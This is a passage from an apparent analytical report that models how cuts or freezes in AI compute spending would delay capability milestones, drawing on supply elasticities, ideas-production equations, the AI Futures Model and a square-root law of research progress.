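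Longer lead times slow growth even without a budget cut, because investors wait longer to see whether the last expansion paid off. Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay that to about 2035. This slowdown has not yet appeared in OpenAI's spending, which Epoch AI expects to triple in 2026. OpenAI rents most of its compute, so it can use data centres that cloud companies began planning earlier.

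When a cut shows up depends on what companies cancel. Fewer chip orders reduce capacity after about half a year, and fewer new data centres after about two years. To include the wait, subtract the lead time from t in the formula above. With capacity growing 2.6-fold a year, the shortfalls are:

| What companies halve | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
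| Chip orders | 19% | 38% | 45% | 48% |
| New data centres, and the chips for them | 0% | 0% | 31% | 43% |

Chips take time to install after delivery. Epoch AI assumes that one or two quarters pass between a chip's sale and its first use.

Companies have good reason to finish data centres they have started. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its value. Contracts also limit how fast a company can cut spending. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its capex for the year. But computing equipment makes up most of the cost of a data centre, so a company that urgently needs cash would save far more by cancelling chip orders than by stopping construction.

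The same delay applies when spending recovers. Suppose a company halves its spending on new data centres for one year and then returns to its old plan. With a two-year lead time, its capacity first falls short a year after its spending returns to normal. The models released before then would make the cut look harmless.

### Do large projects come in indivisible units?

The available examples mostly suggest that a small budget cut would not force a company to cancel a whole data centre and lose a disproportionate amount of compute. One of the largest sites, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. Its cost is less than 5 percent of a year's hyperscaler capex. Edelman and Ho note that companies build such sites in phases, with several buildings. They also expect investors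 to divide a very large expansion into tenfold stages and decide after each one whether to continue.

Rental is divisible too. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre but only part of Colossus 2.

Project size matters more to a single developer than to the industry, because a developer that plans its next model around one new site can't replace the site quickly if the builder cancels it. If only five of the site's seven planned buildings open, the developer can still complete a planned 100-day training run, but it would take 140 days. Chip factories are probably the hardest projects to scale down, though companies can also add capacity by upgrading existing factories. These claims rest on a few examples rather than a systematic record of what companies cancelled when their budgets fell.

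### Which uses of compute companies protect

The leading developers do not yet use most of the world's AI chips, so they could keep growing for a while even if total capacity fell short. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta's AI lab together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and systems that select ads and posts.

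According to Epoch AI's figures from September, the five developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips. That was 38 percent of the about 16 million in operation worldwide if new chips take one quarter to enter service, or 51 percent of 12 million if they take two.

Suppose the five developers start with 38 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and their need for compute quadruples each year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. If world capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the five would need every AI chip in the world after 27 months. If all buyers halved their purchases at the start, the five would reach that point after 15 months. Reallocation could therefore meet the leading developers' needs for about a year even if purchases halved.

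In practice, the five leading developers would run out of other users' chips sooner. They would have to outbid every other user, including customers with long contracts, and some of the chips are in China. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers own 71 percent of the supply, and they would lose revenue by taking chips away from other customers. Google, for instance, uses about half of its machine-learning compute for its cloud business. Once the developers have no more chips to take over, their compute can grow no faster than the world's. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4-fold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capex every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

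A developer can also protect its final training runs by taking compute from experiments or customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers. If final runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used only about 5 percent of the total. Edelman and Ho expected that shifting compute towards training could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in total compute slowed.

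How much a developer gives up by moving chips to research depends on why money ran short. If customers lose interest, researchers can use the idle chips at little extra cost. If investors withdraw while customers still want more than the company can supply, every chip moved to research loses revenue when the company most needs it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disappointing revenue, and in that case training might be easier to protect than the size of the spending cut suggests.

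### How prices respond

A cut in dollars equals a cut in compute only if prices stay the same. If spending falls by a fraction f and the price of compute changes by a fraction c, then

fall in compute bought = 1 − (1 − f) / (1 + c)

Halving spending while prices drop 20 percent reduces the compute bought by 38 percent. If prices rise 30 percent instead, the reduction is 62 percent.

When the whole industry cuts back, the change in price depends on how manufacturers react. The elasticity of supply is the percentage change in the number of chips they sell for a one percent change in price. With an elasticity of e, the amount of compute sold varies as spending to the power e / (1 + e). Halving industry spending then has these effects:

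| Elasticity of supply | Fall in price | Fall in compute bought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 43% | 13% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 4 | 13% | 43% |

These elasticities are illustrative, but the true elasticity should rise with time. In the first months after a cut, manufacturers would rather sell chips cheaply than leave existing factories idle. Over several years they can build fewer factories, so prices recover and buyers lose more compute.

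If only one company cuts spending in a tight market, other buyers take the chips it gives up, so it falls behind its rivals while the world's total compute hardly changes. The market has been tight in 2026. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand for tokens is growing about 10-fold a year and the capacity to supply them 3-fold to 4-fold. In November, Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply. The 30 percent rise in rental prices early in the year cut the compute that a developer could rent on a fixed budget by 23 percent.

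### One cut followed to the training run

Suppose every buyer halves its spending on AI chips and prices fall by 20 percent, so purchases of compute drop by 38 percent. If chips come into use half a year after they are ordered, world capacity is 14 percent below plan after one year and 29 percent below after two. If training compute falls short by the same percentages, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year as in the earlier examples, models arrive about three weeks late after one year and six weeks late after two. Treating the halved budget as a 50 percent cut in training compute would give a delay of three months.

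If a shortage instead raised prices by 30 percent, the delay after two years would be 2.8 months. If prices fell, the five leading developers could avoid the six-week delay by using 53 percent of the world's AI compute rather than 38 percent.

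## When algorithmic progress depends on the compute budget

Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and experiments need compute. A spending cut that also slows this work causes longer delays than the earlier formulas give. Suppose a developer freezes its spending when a milestone is three years away. The milestone slips by a little over two years if algorithms keep improving at their old rate, and by nearly ten if algorithmic progress depends on compute alone. AI has improved too fast since 2025 for compute to be the only driver, so the true delay probably lies between the two.

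### How experiments produce better algorithms

Whitfill and colleagues model this dependence with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms, E is experiment compute and t is time, so the left side is the speed at which algorithms improve. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the compute. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed amount of experiment compute raises efficiency by the same percentage every year, but if β is positive, that percentage shrinks as algorithms get better.

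Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. In the long run, therefore,

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

where both growth rates are continuous, as in the delay formulas. If experiment compute stops growing, algorithms still improve, but more and more slowly.

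*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts λ/β at about 0.95 by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic progress by that of research inputs. It assumes that algorithmic progress is 3-fold a year, a continuous rate of 1.1. At OpenAI, compute had been growing 3.7-fold a year (a rate of 1.3) and staff 2.3-fold (0.85). With two thirds of the weight on compute and one third on staff, the inputs together grew at a rate of 1.15, and 1.1 / 1.15 is about 0.95.

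Under this equation, a one-off cut also causes a longer delay. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, a developer that loses half its compute reaches each level of compute 5.2 months late. Its algorithms eventually fall behind by the same amount, so the total delay settles at 5.2 months. The delay was 3.1 months when algorithms were assumed to improve 3-fold a year regardless of compute.

### From experiments to task length

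The second equation in the model is Y = F(AC), where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and F is any smooth function. The growth rate of Y is then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the elasticity of task length with respect to compute, which Whitfill and colleagues estimate at 0.454. They assume that experiments and final training runs keep fixed shares of research compute, so all three grow at the same rate. Substituting the long-run growth of A gives

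growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

With the estimates above, the multiplier is 0.454 × 1.95, or 0.89. If research compute grows 3.7-fold a year, time horizons should grow 3.2-fold a year, close to the 3.3-fold annual growth that METR measured from 2019 to 2025.

The multiplier is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. For example, if compute growth falls from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, a horizon that doubled every seven months will double every 14. If algorithms instead improved 3-fold a year regardless of compute, the doubling time would rise only to about ten months.

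Whitfill and colleagues make forecasts by dividing past growth in OpenAI's time horizons by past growth in its research compute and applying that ratio to future compute, so they don't need separate values for γ and λ/β. The ratio cannot show that compute caused the growth. OpenAI's staff and the supply of training data also grew steadily over those years, and any two quantities that grow exponentially have a constant ratio of growth rates. The causal claim rests on the assumption that compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, which Whitfill and colleagues call contestable and say they chose partly for simplicity.

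### The test on two model families

If γ is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line for models built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were trained with similar methods but very different amounts of compute. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated the other models' horizons from benchmark scores.

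This gave 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. The regression used one slope for all the points and a separate intercept for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation left after accounting for the intercepts (a partial R² of 0.906).

The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, which left the larger ones with too little data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used the Chinchilla formula to replace each model's actual compute with the amount that a model with the best balance of size and data would have needed to reach the same loss. The partial R² rose to 0.949, though the points still curved slightly.

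They don't consider the evidence decisive, since it comes from only two families. It also tests only part of the model. Algorithms are fixed within a family, so the evidence can show how task length responds to training compute but not whether more experiment compute produces better algorithms. The forecast delays are so long because of that second link.

### Forecasts under OpenAI's projected budget

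Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. To project it to 2030, they used the company's own spending projections, reported by the news site *The Information*, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In their projection, compute grows at about its past pace until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

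| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| Week-long tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| Month-long tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Month-long tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

A slowdown in compute growth delays reaching a given task length at 80 percent reliability more than at 50 percent, because models reach 80 percent later and more of the progress they need falls within the slowdown. If compute growth dropped to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would slip by two years, and one due at the start of 2031 would slip by six.

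In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues account for the slight curve in the test data by letting γ fall as compute grows, which raises the partial R² to 0.972. The delay in reaching week-long tasks then grows from two years to seven, because they require more compute and more of the work falls after 2028. Because a small improvement in fit changes the delay this much, the test does little to constrain the forecast.

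Another appendix adds human researchers by modeling research input as a weighted combination of staff and compute. Staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year when compute growth slows, so halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

The weight of 0.67 for researchers in that calculation is attributed to Ho and Whitfill, but in their essay 0.67 is the weight of compute, so researchers should get 0.33. If compute grows 3.7-fold a year, correcting the weights raises the slowdown only from 43 to 47 percent, because most of it comes from training compute, which raises capability directly. If a shortage of money slows hiring as much as it slows compute, the slowdown is the full 50 percent.

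### Faster progress without faster compute growth

Kinniment and colleagues later reported that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, roughly twice the pace in the data behind the forecasts. If the model's ratio stayed fixed, growth in research compute would have had to accelerate equally, from 3-fold or 4-fold a year to between 8-fold and 15-fold.

OpenAI's compute spending is growing about 3-fold a year and Anthropic's about 4-fold. If compute per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, their compute grows about 4-fold to 6-fold a year. The exact pace of the time horizon is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that changing the set of tasks moved the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days, though both figures are far below seven months.

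A single large training run could make progress look faster for a while, because an unusually big increase in compute makes later capabilities arrive sooner. Todd suggested this when Anthropic's Mythos model beat the trend on coding tasks in early 2026. METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data, including its training compute, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their previous pace and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

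The acceleration seems to have happened in two stages. The first is the 2024 speed-up described earlier, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. The training method is therefore a more likely cause of the speed-up than a general rise in compute.

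The second stage began in late 2025. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes most of the gains from reasoning models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI systems helping with the research. Whitfill and colleagues had excluded this possibility and said their model would hold only while compute remained the bottleneck.

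The ratio of horizon growth to compute growth has therefore risen from about 1 in the 2018–2025 data to between 1.3 and 1.6, so the published dates are too late. The horizon at 50 percent reliability would reach month-long tasks (about 170 working hours) around September 2027 if it grew tenfold a year from 27 hours in November 2026. OpenAI's projected compute slowdown would not delay that milestone, because it starts in 2028.

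The higher ratio doesn't by itself shorten delays to milestones after 2028. If progress remains proportional to compute growth, cutting that growth to a third triples the remaining time, whatever the ratio. But that proportionality is in doubt if the pace of progress doubles without a matching change in compute.

The ratio could also fall again. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that if reinforcement learning produced a one-off gain, with two years of unusually fast doubling, models' time horizons would end up about ten times longer than on the old trend. Progress would then return to the old ratio from a higher starting point, and milestones would arrive about two years earlier than originally forecast.

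### Do better algorithms need larger training runs?

Compute can also affect algorithmic progress because some methods, such as the Transformer, help large training runs more than small ones. Their measured benefit therefore grows with compute budgets, even if nobody has a new idea.

If reducible loss falls as C^(−p) with an old method and as C^(−q) with a new one, where C is training compute and q is larger than p, the new method's advantage grows with compute. Measured as how many times more compute the old method needs to reach the same loss, the advantage grows as C^(1 − p/q), where C is now the old method's compute. If q is a third larger than p, the exponent is 0.25, and each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the advantage by 1.8.

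Gundlach and colleagues looked for such effects by training small language models with up to 29 million parameters. They removed modern improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, the design that preceded the Transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

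When they trained models of different sizes, the Transformer's loss fell faster with compute than the LSTM's. The other improvements since 2017 hardly changed the slope. Extending the curves to the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gave these gains over an LSTM:

| Source of the gain | Compute saved | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
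| Chinchilla balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | No |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | |

The top two rows make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the same period. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold, including a 7-fold gain from the Transformer, which is about 20 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

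The result's weak point is that it extends the curves about five tenfold steps beyond the largest LSTMs, which used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI regards this as a heroic assumption, since the effect of scale could change at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in slopes is 25 percent larger or smaller, but this check doesn't cover the possibility that the curves bend. They also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better.

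Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses larger figures from an earlier version of the paper to estimate how fast algorithms would have improved at a fixed compute budget. From 2017 to 2025, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months for developers whose compute kept growing. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled only every 13 months, with nearly all of the gain coming from the Transformer.

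Forethought thinks even this may understate the importance of scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as a fixed 2-fold gain. Other studies estimated 7-fold to 20-fold gains and found that the gain grows with compute. Reinforcement learning for reasoning may also need a certain scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes.

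A developer that cuts its budget does not necessarily lose the Transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models seems to gain 63 percent in efficiency a year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant 2-fold advantage over an ordinary Transformer. A developer planning for 2027 already uses Transformers, so the question is whether its next improvements will depend on scale as much as past ones did.

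There are reasons to expect algorithmic progress to depend to some extent on the compute budget. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good in small runs and fail in large ones. A researcher with a small budget could also discard a method that would have worked well at scale. Forethought concludes that if past gains came mainly from scale, algorithms will erode a cap on the size of training runs more slowly than the usual 3-fold a year.

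Improvements in data suggest that progress depends less on the compute budget. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the effect of switching from GPT-2's training recipe to that of OLMo 2, a recent open model, with the effect of switching from a 2019 collection of web text to a 2025 one. Better data contributed more than the better recipe. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities rose in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Data work still needs some compute, for example to generate and filter text, but much of it depends on people and on money spent outside the data centre.

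### Researchers or compute?

Some people who study AI research argue that algorithmic progress depends mainly on the people (and increasingly the AI systems) doing the work. Better researchers choose more informative experiments, notice problems earlier and learn more from each run. If they are right, a developer that lost compute but kept its researchers could keep improving its algorithms at nearly the old rate.

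How far this works depends on how easily researchers can replace compute. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson uses a standard economic formula for two inputs that complement each other:

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is total research input, L is labour and K is experiment compute, both relative to today. If ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. With ρ = −0.2, one of the values Davidson considers, unlimited labour alone would raise R at most about 30-fold.

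The same formula, with its equal weights, also gives the effect of cutting compute while the team stays the same size. Researchers can offset a good part of a moderate cut but cannot make up for a severe one, so losing half the experiment compute lowers R by 30 percent, while losing 90 percent lowers it by 72 percent. If algorithms were improving 3-fold a year before the cut and λ is 1, they would at first improve about 2.2-fold a year after the halving and 1.4-fold after the 90 percent cut.

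A forum commenter on that essay objected that the ratio of researchers to compute has changed by orders of magnitude, and that one would have become a hard bottleneck long ago if the two were strong complements. Davidson found the objection persuasive against the simple formula and concluded that ρ should be above −0.2. He thought the objection was weaker if the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest models, because those experiments need more compute as the models grow. If a developer's compute and the size of its final runs both grow tenfold, it can run no more full-size experiments than before.

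The recent acceleration also suggests that labour matters. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that compute growth has not sped up at the leading developers, while growth in research labour has, mostly because of AI. If compute were the strict bottleneck, the extra labour would have made little difference, but progress roughly doubled in speed. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, but that compute could still become the constraint later, or the best algorithms could need larger runs.

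The historical data are too limited to settle the question. Ho and Whitfill explain that their measures of research input miss a great deal, such as ideas borrowed from other fields. Language models, for instance, use residual connections, a technique that draws heavily on computer vision research. Their measure of research output is only an average rate of improvement, which may hide periods of faster and slower progress. Estimates of λ/β based on the number of published papers, instead of one company's staff and compute, are above 1 but have very wide error bars.

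Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. A company could assign compute budgets to its researchers at random and measure how much those with less compute still achieve. This would give direct evidence about the effect of a spending cut, because compute would vary while the researchers' ability stayed roughly constant. Other experiments could test how often methods found in small runs also work in large ones, or measure how much progress comes from data alone. The most relevant tests need a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

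### A spending freeze under each assumption

The earlier example of a spending freeze shows how much the answer matters. Before the developer's spending stops growing, it rises 3-fold a year, while price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Every row of the table starts from that 3-fold algorithmic progress and assumes that staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year.

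| What drives algorithmic progress | Yearly improvement in algorithms after the freeze | A milestone three years away now takes |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers alone | 3.0-fold | 5.3 years |
| Researchers, but half the gain needs larger training runs | 2.0-fold | 7.5 years |
| Two thirds researchers, one third compute | 1.8-fold | 8.2 years |
| One third researchers, two thirds compute | 1.5-fold | 10.7 years |
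| Compute alone | 1.3-fold | 12.8 years |

The middle rows seem most reasonable for human-led research. The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the acceleration since 2024, and the top row leaves out both the need for experiments and the evidence that some methods work only at scale. If the freeze came from a shortage of money, hiring would probably slow too, which would lengthen the delays in every row except the bottom one.

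These figures assume that algorithmic progress slows to its long-run rate immediately, but the slowdown would be gradual. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this transition because it takes only months when compute is growing quickly, but it takes much longer after a freeze. With compute as the only driver and λ = 1, algorithms would still be improving at about half their old rate a year into a freeze. Including the transition, the milestone would take about 11 years instead of 12.8, or 9.5 years if λ is 0.5.

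The effect could also lag behind the freeze, as in the discussion of Nesov's estimate. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that the lag is perhaps two to three years. With that lag, a milestone three years away would arrive nearly on time, and most of the delay would fall on later milestones.

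## When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. A compute cut that delays one system therefore also delays the research that system would have done, so early delays can compound. But AI labour is plentiful and may make up for some of the experiments that the cut prevents. In a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a developer that loses 90 percent of its research compute progresses about six times more slowly than one that stops adding compute. The estimate depends heavily on surveys and judgement.

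### Compute that runs the researchers

Automated researchers run on chips, as their experiments do, so a cut in chips reduces both the number of researchers and the experiments they can run, whereas a human team would keep its researchers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for how the two combine. The speed of software progress is proportional to

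labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The formula comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The title refers to a productivity figure Anthropic gave for its Mythos Preview model. One reading of the figure is that Anthropic would value having the model as much as having its technical staff work four times as many hours. Under the formula, four times the labour speeds up software progress 2.1-fold (4^0.55), enough to offset a 5.4-fold cut in compute for experiments.

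The offset works only if the cut doesn't also remove the extra labour. If AI did all the research and the amount of labour fell in proportion to the number of chips, a tenfold cut would slow software progress tenfold, compared with 2.8-fold for a human team of unchanged size.

The real effect of losing automated researchers is probably smaller, because research effort grows much more slowly than the number of copies working in parallel. The AI Futures Project estimates that 100 times the coding labour only about doubles research effort, while ten times the experiment compute multiplies it by 2.5. On those figures, losing nine tenths of both the copies and the experiment compute would cut research effort by a factor of 3.5.

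The same question affects the interpretation of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR attributed about 80 percent of it to AI. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute to test their extra ideas. Under the formula, doubling labour alone makes software progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for the added compute lowers AI's share to under half. If so, restricting research compute would undo more of the acceleration than METR's figure implies. The evidence does not settle the matter. METR says much of what it saw and could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

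### How the AI Futures Model works

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the automation of AI research into three stages. In the first, AI systems learn to do all of a company's coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder. In the second, they acquire research taste, skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results, until they match the best human researcher. In the third, they improve AI without needing people.

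The model extends the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute the first milestone requires. It then calculates how quickly a company reaches that milestone, given its compute, its staff and the help it already receives from AI. More coding labour alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold, because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Further acceleration has to come mainly from better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment.

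### Effective compute as a stock

In several models of automated research, effective compute is E = C × S, where C is all the training compute a company has ever used and S is the efficiency of its latest algorithms. This definition causes problems when compute falls suddenly, because the company loses future computation but keeps the AI models it has already trained.

Both ways of putting a tenfold cut into this formula are wrong. Dividing C by ten overstates the slowdown, because it treats the company as if it had lost nine tenths of its past training. Leaving C alone and letting S grow understates it, because each new algorithm then also improves training runs the company finished years earlier.

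The analysis of a tenfold cut therefore modifies the AI Futures Model so that effective compute accumulates as

dE/dt = T × S

where T is the amount of training computation per year. A new algorithm raises the value of computation done from then on and leaves earlier computation as it was.

For example, suppose software improves tenfold a year in every case, and the number of chips stays fixed after the cut. A company that starts with one unit of effective compute then has:

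| Years after the cut | No cut | Past compute divided by ten | New algorithms improve all past compute | New algorithms improve only new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10.9 |

In the last column, growth drops to a tenth of its old rate on the day of the cut. It recovers to about half the old rate after a year and 92 percent after two, because the old stock becomes smaller relative to what the company adds with better software. By then the result is close to that of dividing past compute by ten, so the choice of method matters most in the first year or so.

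### Deriving the slowdown from a tenfold cut

The table leaves out the harm that spending cuts do to software research. In the ideas-production equation from the previous section, software efficiency S grows at the rate s = R / S^β, where R is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let x be the factor by which a tenfold cut lowers R.

Suppose two companies have the same capability, and so the same E. One freezes its compute, and the other cuts its compute tenfold and then freezes it. Primes mark the second company's values, and the second company is slower by a factor of N = s / s′.

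Once growth has settled down, effective compute grows at the same rate as software efficiency, so s = T × S / E. The second company has T′ = T / 10, which gives

N = 10 × S / S′, and so S′ / S = 10 / N

The second company therefore needs better software to reach the same capability with fewer chips. But better software also means that it has used up more of the easy ideas. From the ideas-production equation,

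N = x × (S′ / S)^β = x × (10 / N)^β

and solving for N gives

N = (x × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

N always lies between x and 10. If ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0), N equals x, the slowdown from lost research effort alone. If they get harder to find very quickly, better software can't make up for the missing chips, and N approaches 10.

With x = 2.5 and an illustrative β of 1.7, N = (2.5 × 50)^(1/2.7), or about 6. At each capability level, the second company's software is 10/6, or 1.7 times, as efficient as the first company's. Other values give:

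| β | Research effort falls 2.5-fold | Falls 3.2-fold | Falls 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| 1.7 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 8.4 |

Simulations with the modified AI Futures Model give a median slowdown factor of about 6, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. At the median settings, the factor ranges only from 5.2 to about 6, depending on the capability level when the cut happens. A cut two years before the Automated Coder gives a factor of about 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

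Ho and Whitfill's estimates from the previous section provide a rough check. They put two thirds of the weight on compute and the ratio λ/β at 0.95. With these values, the formula gives a slowdown of 3.7 for λ = 0.5 and 6.9 for λ = 1, both inside the interval.

A sixfold slowdown is much worse than the ten-month delay that the simple formula gives for a 90 percent cut, mainly because compute never starts growing again. Progress that would take a year on frozen compute would take six years on a tenth of that compute. The loss would be even larger compared with a company whose compute keeps growing.

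The same formula works for smaller cuts. If each halving of compute reduces research effort by the same proportion, halving compute makes progress about 1.7 times slower, and cutting it to a quarter makes it 2.9 times slower.

The model treats all AI training as one continuous run, but companies sometimes start again from scratch, which sets them back much more when their budget is small. The published slowdown is therefore too low, if anything. The model also assumes that a company cuts training, experiments and automated researchers equally. A company that could choose would protect whichever mattered most, which would reduce the slowdown somewhat.

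### When compute stops growing

A separate calculation with the AI Futures Model covered the case where compute stops growing but does not fall. It used the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders. His default forecast was automated coding in 2030 and superintelligence 16 months later.

| Compute stops growing | Automated coding arrives | From automated coding to superintelligence |
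|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| At the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| At the start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

Stopping growth in 2027 delays automated coding by nine years, while stopping it in 2029 delays it by only one. A later stop should cause a shorter delay because less progress remains, but the simple growth-cut formula would multiply the remaining time by the same factor in both cases. Here the factor is about four for the 2027 stop and less than two for the 2029 stop.

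The factor shrinks because a freeze slows software only gradually, as the shortfall in experiment compute builds up. The AI Futures Project estimates that experiment compute supplies about 70 percent of the growth in research effort. Without that contribution, software progress eventually falls to about 30 percent of its normal rate, but it averages roughly half over the first 12 years. Losing the growth in training compute as well halves progress again, which gives the fourfold slowdown of the 2027 freeze. A milestone 14 months away arrives before most of the slowdown takes effect.

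The default dates are now out of date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, a freeze starting in January 2027 would come late, and by the model's logic the delay would be closer to the one-year figure than the nine-year one, though the period after automated coding would still lengthen considerably.

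The revision also casts some doubt on the model itself. Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to imply that AI is speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was below 4 percent under even the most aggressive version of their model. They tested several explanations for the miss but reached no firm conclusion. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure, the median date for replacing human researchers moved to February 2027. The slowdown estimates come from the model before this correction, and nobody has yet shown how much the correction would change them.

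### A square-root law

The economist Li Gan uses a simpler relation in two papers from November 2026. In both Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, and Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, capability F advances at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (compute for capability research)^0.5

Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. AI's own contribution to research, φ(F), grows tenfold between automated coding (F = 0) and AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task (F = 1). Moving from F = 0 to F = 1 takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, and half of it goes to capability research. Progress accelerates, so the second half of the scale takes only about three months.

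At any given capability, a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. That is just below the range from the AI Futures Model. The results differ because Gan uses one equation for everything, while in the AI Futures Model a cut reduces both the search for better software and the training that puts it to use.

If compute keeps doubling every six months after the cut, solving Gan's equation gives these times:

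| Change at the start of the 18 months | Time to the final milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | |
| Research compute halved | 22 months | 4 months |
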